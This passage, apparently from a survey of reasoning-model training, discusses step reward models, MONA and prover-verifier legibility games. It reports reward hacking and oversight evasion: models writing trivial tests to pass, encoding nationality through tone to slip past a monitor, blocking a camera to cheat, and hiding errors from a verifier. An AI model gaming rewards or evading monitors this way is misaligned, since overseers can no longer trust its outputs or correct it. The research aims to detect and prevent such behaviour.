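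The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. The researchers therefore used their large process reward model instead of humans to label solutions, and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of them. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the two methods performed about equally well, which may explain why the DeepMind team had seen so little difference in final answers.

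Safer training methods often make models perform somewhat worse, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it also improved results. However, Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to select solutions and deliberately did not train the solution-writing model on its scores. They found that step labels make a reward model better at evaluating solutions, but they did not test whether a model trained on its scores would keep reasoning in ways that people endorse.

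The reward model could also accept incorrect steps. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, one for each colour, but did not account for Bob then holding two balls of the colour Alice had given him. The reward model accepted the step. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded each time it made this mistake.

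### Labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and the harder the problem, the more expert the labeller has to be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the cost by redefining a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. They took a partial solution, had a language model complete it several times, and checked the final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the resulting label as

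c = correct completions / all completions

If six of eight completions from a step reach the right answer, the step's label is 0.75. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder version that labels a step good if at least one completion succeeds. The method in the 2024 paper uses less compute by starting from the middle of a solution. If no completion from there succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, and the search then divides that half in two.

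The labels were accurate enough to be useful. With four completions per step, the cruder version agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86% of 160 steps. More completions made it less accurate, because they gave a bad step more chances to lead to the right answer at least once. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained on the step scores. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on a harder set. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

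After that training, the reward model was no longer better than a majority vote at choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to harder problems. Before training, the reward model's choices were correct 37.3% of the time and the vote's 35.1%. Afterwards, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. The researchers concluded that their original reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger model it had helped to produce.

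The more serious problem for keeping reasoning human-like is that automatic labels estimate a step's value rather than its correctness. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) separates the two, with value being the chance that a step leads to a correct final answer. If one step in the earlier leap-year programming task were to open the test file and copy out the five years, all eight completions would pass the tests and the step would get a label of 1. A legitimate step about century years might get only 0.75, because some completions would go on to make mistakes in the code. Since the step labels are based on final outcomes, they miss any shortcut that the outcome check misses.

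The labels can also be wrong about ordinary mathematics. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a sound step gets a bad label if the model completing the solution is too weak to finish it. The opposite mistake matters more for reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that a later correction can make the original error look like a good step.

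Some newer methods rely on outcomes even more openly. PRIME, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives its step rewards from final results without a separate labelling stage. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep some step labels but add cheaper outcome labels, which also help teach the model about earlier steps. Their model improved results over an established process reward model by an average of 5.6% when its scores guided a search for solutions, but by only 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

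### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough by hand. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek found such models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

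The first objection has grown stronger as chains of thought have lengthened. A chain of thought that runs to thousands of words, in which the model tries an idea, writes "wait" and starts again, is much harder to divide into steps than a four-line solution. A grader also has to decide whether a sensible but unsuccessful guess was a bad step. Later work broadly supports the third objection, though "inevitably" is a strong word given that Wang and colleagues got real improvements from a short round of training. *VeriGate* (2026) describes models that exploit quirks in a step scorer without reasoning any better. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook warns that a scorer that rates plausible steps above valid ones may teach a model "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

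None of the three objections is about whether the reasoning stays human-like. DeepSeek saw human patterns of thought as a limit to escape, so it would have had little reason to favor a method because it preserved them.

### Where step rewards stand now

*PRO-Step* (2026) reports that research on process reward models has continued mainly in subjects where logic can settle whether a step is right. It extends the method to questions that a model answers by looking up documents, where each step must both follow logically and be supported by the documents found. *BioPRM* (2026) applies the method to laboratory protocols in biology. Even in mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and do worse than ordinary language models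 asked to criticise each step.

In response, some newer process reward models write a critique of each step before scoring it, so a developer can see the reasons given for the score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned scorer is as easy to game as any other reward model, and proposes having an ordinary program check each step instead. Such a program is much harder to fool, but it can only check properties that someone has written down as rules. A third method, Posterior GRPO, rewards a programming model for the quality of its reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so the model can't earn reward for good-sounding reasoning when its code is broken. This would not by itself stop the leap-year shortcut, because that code passes its tests, so the quality grader would have to catch it.

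The most impressive results have come from grading complete proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and that many problems ask for a proof, with no numerical answer to check. They had mathematicians score proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and predicts the score a mathematician would give it.

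Shao and colleagues at first rewarded the verifier only for getting the score right, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof a low score even if it invented the faults it cited. They then added another grader to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as judged by this grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

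The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model must follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. Provided the response is in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment)

A model gets more reward for admitting that its proof fails than for bluffing. If it writes a worthless proof and declares it perfect, it gets 0. If it admits that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it gets 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment gets the full 1.

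The resulting model used a great deal of extra computing to generate, check and revise proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs. These rewards depend on rigour, so they avoid the main fault of automatic step labels. However, people had a smaller part in producing them as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier and its checker produced all the new labels, although Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

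### Shown work and private reasoning

In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the model wrote its steps once, and that text was both its reasoning and its answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a separate response, and a developer can grade the steps of either.

The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* grades the response. The proof and the self-assessment have to meet a standard that mathematicians set, but the chain of thought before them is not rewarded for being rigorous or recognisable. The verifier doesn't directly limit how the model searches for a proof, so the model can use any method, however strange, that ends in a proof the verifier accepts. For the chain of thought, this is still outcome-based reinforcement learning, with the proof as the outcome. Grading the proof does help readers check the result, and it limits the final argument to something an expert can follow.

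Grading the chain of thought itself would cover more of the model's reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning for correctness but did score it for harmlessness. On general requests, one reward model judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while another checked both the summary and the chain of thought for harmful content. In the leap-year task, a grader that reads the chain of thought could penalise the decision to open the test file, but the model might then stop writing the decision down and open the file anyway. Grading only the shown work creates less of this risk, because the model can still reason candidly in its chain of thought without being penalised.

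Even if every step were graded correctly, the grades would apply only to the written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced the answer, as the hint experiments showed.

### Correct steps and human steps

A reasoning step can be correct even if no person would take it. The program Lean checks that each step of a formal proof is valid, but not whether a mathematician would have thought of the step or could see its purpose. Rewarding correctness alone therefore does little to keep reasoning human-like.

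Human labels can do more because they usually measure more than correctness. Lightman and colleagues told their workers to accept a step only if it was reasonable in context and any calculations in it were easy to verify. They also withheld model solutions from the workers to avoid favouring one route to the answer. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, goes further and instructs its labeller to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. Such rules reward steps that people can follow, whether or not people would have come up with them.

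Rewarding only steps that graders can easily check would teach a model to avoid steps that are right and important but very laborious to check. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about designing computer chips. Outcome feedback needs only measurements such as power use and area, while process feedback needs someone who understands chip layouts well enough to judge each decision. Once a model is more capable than its graders, they must either reject good steps they can't follow or approve steps without understanding them.

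Judging steps one by one also does not constrain the overall plan. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their model solved in only about one attempt in a thousand. The successful solution applied several standard trigonometric identities in an order that was far from obvious. That counts as ingenuity in mathematics, but an agent working on a company's computers might likewise combine ordinary actions into a plan that no employee would consider, and a grader that looked only for faulty steps would find none. Asking an overseer whether each action is wise, given where it might lead, is a more demanding test than asking whether it is correct.

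Mathematics is also where the choice between rewarding process and rewarding outcome matters least. Uesato and colleagues expect the two to agree more closely there than elsewhere, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour may improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Step grades would be most useful in such cases, but they are also hardest to obtain there. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

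## Can an overseer's approval of each step replace rewards for outcomes?

A person can often judge whether an agent's action looks like a good idea, even when nobody can tell whether it is correct. Some safety researchers want to train models on that judgement alone. An overseer (a person, a team or another model) rates each action on its likely consequences before they happen, and never revises the rating afterwards. The model gets no extra reward for a plan that works if the overseer couldn't see why it would work.

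### Judging actions in advance

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. A goal-directed agent has an objective and takes whatever actions it expects to further it. An approval-directed agent, as Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines it, picks the action a that maximises

V(a) = how good the operator would judge a to be, on reflection

An agent that maximises a company's profit has a reason to deceive the auditors whenever doing so would increase profit, whereas an approval-directed agent has a reason to deceive them only if its operator would approve of the deception. Rating an action is also easier for the operator than evaluating everything that might follow from it.

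Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, applies similar thinking to machine learning in general. One of its examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the returns from its decisions, so that it learns what looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a supervisor, who would have AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer the second approach because it works for tasks that provide no outcomes to train on, such as forecasts decades ahead, and because it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. But they acknowledge that training a whole system on its results nearly always improves whatever metric the developers track, and that such training had already displaced more structured systems in vision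 and language.

People called this idea process-based supervision, which has caused some confusion. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that "process supervision" has come to mean any reward for individual steps, such as the step scores used in mathematics. Developers usually still train the model to maximise the sum of those rewards, so training can reinforce an early step because it leads to higher rewards later.

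### Two training objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper Lindner co-wrote, remove that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximises the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

where r is the reward for each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

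r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores all later rewards. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer's forecasts teach it to.

Suppose a model has to write tests for the leap-year function and then the function itself. The overseer rates the tests, and the model is then rewarded for the share of them its function passes. Thorough tests, which include 1900 and 2000, get a rating of 0.9, but the model's functions pass only 60% of them on average. The model could instead write the same test for 2024 ten times. The overseer finds this odd and rates it 0.6, but a function that returns "yes" for every year will pass all ten.

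| | Rating for the tests | Reward for the function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The same easy test ten times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 compares the totals, so it teaches the model to write the easy tests. MONA compares only the ratings when it trains the first step, so the model learns to write the tests rated 0.9 instead of the easy ones rated 0.6. The overseer only has to rate the easy tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't realise that they are preparation for a cheat.

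Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can influence that thing and, through it, the reward in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while under MONA this is limited to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present opinion, but none to arrange for high rewards later.

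The proof covers only incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model might prepare an exploit by accident, because the preparation happened to look good to the overseer, or because it had picked up a goal of its own.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

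The first task was like the leap-year example, with 649 programming problems for training. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for each problem and then the code. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged, so the function passed all ten. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse code, judged by tests the researchers had held back.

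The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Lindner also told Filan that the rater probably had a slight preference for comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. If the rater had been indifferent to coverage, MONA would have given the model no reason to either choose or avoid easy tests.

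In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

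MONA reached roughly that score, while ordinary training exceeded it with almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had been conveying nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English. The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused this, because in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it instead of stating it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

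The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but was supposed to push in only one. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that the DeepMind team had released for agents with neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop cheating, which suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

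The researchers chose or built these tasks to bring out exploits that take more than one step. The results show that MONA can remove such exploits, but not how common they are in ordinary training or how much MONA would reduce performance where the outcome reward is sound. The team also expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a series of auctions. The agents tried collusion but never settled into it, so the task couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

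### Where the approval comes from

The agent in Camera Dropbox had an unusually good overseer. Its approval came from a calculation based on a policy that already did the task in the intended way. Real overseers have to form their own view, and Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to do so, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
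| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may make a bad action look useful |
| Consults a prediction market or research team | They may predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The overseer may complete an exploit unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any exploit that works in the simulator |
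| Has the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. To test a method further down the list, they returned to the loan task and had a frozen copy of the model make each decision from the summary. They used the frozen copy's score as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to slant its summaries in ways that swayed the frozen copy, so nationality affected the decisions again even though the training was still myopic.

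An overseer who only imagines the outcome can have a similar problem. Filan gave Lindner an example from Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps would have to look at least as good as honest ones.

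Filan said this goes wrong when the overseer foresees a plan's good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result gives the plan no credit for it, and one who also sees the means will reject the plan. Lindner thought this failure would be rare for a person thinking a plan through, but accepted that a prediction market could fail in this way. Filan suggested delegation as another case. If an AI sets up a company to pursue some target, the overseer may be confident that the company will hit the target without knowing how. Lindner said the team had no general answer for how to choose an approval signal.

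Heath made a first attempt to replace the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

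### A ceiling set by foresight

In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other research on oversight tries to widen the beam so that people can evaluate more strategies, while MONA removes the model's incentive to use strategies outside it. That sounds as if it would limit the model to what imitation can achieve, and Lindner told Filan that MONA lies on a spectrum between imitation and full training on outcomes.

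MONA's performance ceiling is higher than imitation's because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over immediately afterwards. A chess program trained this way would choose the move after which the expert would most like to take over. It could always choose the expert's own move, so if the training works perfectly, it will do at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. If the overseer could forecast outcomes perfectly, MONA could find the best possible strategy.

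MONA also optimises harder than imitation does. Imitation gives a model no incentive to find flaws in people's judgement, whereas MONA trains an agent to find the action with the highest rating, even if that rating is a mistake. Approval therefore limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan, but not how hard it optimises each step. The imitation ceiling limits both methods and optimisation, and MONA replaces only part of the limit on methods.

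### What the ceiling costs

Ruling out strategies that nobody understands will also exclude some very good ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that people can't understand. People can build it and see what happens, or refuse and give up many of the things the AI could do.

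Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some openings that AI introduced look wrong at first but make sense about ten moves later, in a game that typically lasts 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. This would measure how much relying on approval limits performance much better than arguing over one move.

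Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, doubts that an AI trained this way could achieve anything significant. Byrnes compares it to an employee who cares only about how the next step would look if the boss audited it, not about whether the project succeeds. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Nothing else in the training favours progress, so the auditor must pick this proposal out from perhaps a million similar ones that would not advance the project, not merely find it reasonable. Byrnes expects this problem to be especially severe for actions meant to gather information.

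In the discussion below the DeepMind post, Shah is more optimistic about everyday tasks. An overseer watching an agent book a restaurant might carelessly approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes. For harder work, Lindner relies on overseers being able to judge ideas they would not have come up with themselves, and told Filan that students often bring research proposals that are clearly good but that Lindner would not have thought of.

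These replies are convincing where the overseer can follow the work and recognise a good idea once someone has proposed it. They are less convincing in the bolt supplier example, where the overseer would have to understand most of the project to judge one email. Experts or AI assistants could help, but Lindner says that good approval feedback is expensive, and relying on a stronger predictor brings back the problem of results achieved by hidden means.

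The DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious damage. The team saw MONA as a method for later systems whose exploits people might not notice.

### What fits inside one step

MONA does nothing about tricks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or, if the tests are already in view, writing a leap-year function that looks up stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw the lookup trick in their programming task, where the model sometimes wrote a separate case for each test. They discouraged it with a penalty for long code, the kind of patch that MONA was supposed to make less necessary.

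Persuasion may be the hardest of these exploits to fix. Byrnes expects that a model that has to justify each step will give increasingly elaborate explanations. These could become subtly manipulative, and even false where the auditor can't check them. Byrnes still considers this much less dangerous than a model that learns to seize power, and agrees that the method solves the narrow problem of training that rewards real-world power-seeking.

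Smaller steps leave less room for exploits. Lindner advises using the largest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. On a research task, the overseer might review the agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. But nobody knows how small a step would have to be for a system much more capable than its overseers.

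For a reasoning model, a step may also include a long chain of thought. Byrnes describes a version of the proposal in which an AI thinks for five hours, unseen by anyone, and then submits an email for approval. Its training rewards it for thinking well, which may involve planning, having its own goals and finding strategies no person would consider. Goals that extend beyond the next review may go uncorrected as long as they also help it win approval. The monitors in the DeepMind experiments saw everything the models wrote, but overseers who approve only a reasoning model's actions leave its reasoning unconstrained, as DeepSeek's proof verifier did.

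## Can a model be rewarded for readable reasoning?

Developers can constrain the reasoning behind a model's actions by rewarding the model for writing it in a form that people can follow. Grading readability is easier than judging each step, because the grader doesn't have to know whether a step is right or a plan is wise. DeepSeek computed its version of this reward from a word count, without a grader.

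### Counting words in the right language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began reinforcement learning without any human examples of reasoning, sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the switching to the underlying model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The switching was worst when the training questions also came in several languages.

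DeepSeek made two changes for DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

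Suppose the target language is English, and a chain of thought about the leap-year function has 200 words, of which 30 are Chinese. Its language reward is 170 / 200 = 0.85. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards, so if passing the tests earns 1, the attempt earns 1.85. The same solution with all its reasoning in English would earn 2. A failed attempt reasoned in English would earn 1, and so would a correct solution reasoned entirely in Chinese. Among correct solutions, training therefore favours the ones reasoned in English.

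DeepSeek tested the reward on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from the same starting examples. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training, while with the reward it stayed consistent. The reward made little difference to the model's performance in mathematics and made it slightly worse at coding, a loss DeepSeek accepted for readability. The experiment also suggests that good examples are not enough to keep reasoning readable, since the small model had learned from them and its language still became less consistent without the reward.

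This fix is easy to apply, but it addresses only a narrow problem. The formula measures vocabulary, so a clear English account of a dishonest plan gets the maximum score, and so does a string of English words that makes no sense.

### English words that nobody can read

A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, quotes OpenAI's o3 model as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". All five words are English, so the language reward for this phrase would be 1.

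Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works with OpenAI, has read many chains of thought that users never see. In August 2026, 凤凰网 reported on a podcast interview in which Schoen described words that became far more common as training went on, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimated that the model used these words in roughly their normal English sense about a third of the time, and that their meaning was otherwise too vague to identify. In one case, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on with the mathematics. These are Schoen's impressions rather than measurements, but few outsiders have seen as much of this text.

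Other reports of gibberish have held up less well. One experiment found that DeepSeek-R1 often lapsed into nonsense on difficult science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions but used a different company to host the model. A language model graded each chain of thought for illegibility, and the average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish.

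The most likely explanation is that the first company had misconfigured its servers, so the nonsense was weak evidence of how DeepSeek had trained the model. The researcher behind the original experiment found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. However, nostalgebraist considers o3's odd vocabulary a different phenomenon. The faulty R1 text looked like words picked at random, while o3 kept repeating the same few words.

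One of the two main explanations for o3's odd vocabulary is that the words are useless. The commenter who quoted o3 compares them to the way a language drifts when nothing keeps it stable, and points out that an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row. Outcome-based training could easily produce such words, because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt, useful or not. If this explanation is right, developers could remove the words without making the model less capable.

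The other explanation is that the words have private meanings. Schoen compares them to the shorthand people use in notes to themselves, and some have a fairly stable use. The model often uses "craft" when it stops reasoning and starts composing its answer, as in "let's craft message to final". It also used "Myself", capitalized, to mean the copy of it that was running. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, it reasoned that Myself could defect because it would disappear after collecting the reward. A monitor that took "Myself" in its ordinary sense might misread that reasoning.

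In the extreme case, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls a private code, a model's answers stay the same while the meaning of its reasoning changes. The text could then be very informative, but only to readers who knew the code.

Each explanation is probably true of some words. "Craft" and "Myself" seem to serve a function in the reasoning, while the repeated "disclaim" looks like a leftover with no function. Researchers could test a word by deleting it from the reasoning and checking whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, a model rewarded for ordinary English would have to express the same thing another way or do without it.

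### Rewarding brevity

Shorthand is more useful to a model that loses reward for every extra word. Developers have a good reason to impose this penalty, since each token uses computing power, but it discourages readable reasoning.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps with a length penalty. Another language model then rated the chains of thought for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scale that Emmons and colleagues devised. Anwar's team combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product.

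| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

After 200 steps, the average score on the science questions was about 3.46 (√12), which is what a chain of thought gets with 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage. Such a text is perfectly legible but leaves out something minor. The loss was modest, but the training was short and the scores were still falling when it stopped. Although the model trained only on science questions, its reasoning on competition mathematics also became less complete. Anwar and colleagues recovered part of the loss with further training designed to make the reasoning more informative.

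DeepSeek's language reward would not have prevented this decline, because a model that leaves out half its reasoning and writes the rest in English still gets the full reward.

### Training against a weaker reader

A better measure of readability would involve an actual reader. In 2024, before reasoning models were widely used, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their reader was a much weaker language model that judged whether a solution was correct. They hoped that if a weak model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, a person in a hurry could too.

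In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They struggled most with problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

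To counter this, the researchers set two models against each other. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions. The verifier, whose pretraining used about a thousandth as much computing, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept. In the sneaky role, it tries to get a wrong solution accepted. Each round of training has two stages:

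1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns, in both roles, to write solutions that the new verifier finds convincing.

Both models restart each round from their original parameters, so only the verifier's examples change. A trick that fools the verifier in one round appears among the wrong solutions in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

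The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its correctness suits the prover's role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. For four solutions with an average score of 1, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
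|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 3 | −2 | +2 |
| Right and fairly convincing | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Right but hard to check | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training worked less well with it. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

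The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then correctly calculated from that error that the father was 75.

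Meanwhile, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before any reinforcement learning, and considerably more of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people, since the reward used no human judgements.

The method produced less accurate models than rewarding correct answers alone, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. OpenAI says the method kept half the improvement in accuracy that came from rewarding correct answers alone. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), gives the final accuracy as about 60% with the game and 80% without it.

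The method also depends on the gap in capability between the two models. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool. A developer can pick a verifier of the right size, but can't control how much more capable its models become than the people who have to read their reasoning. The experiments also covered only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers.

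### Letting one model solve and another explain

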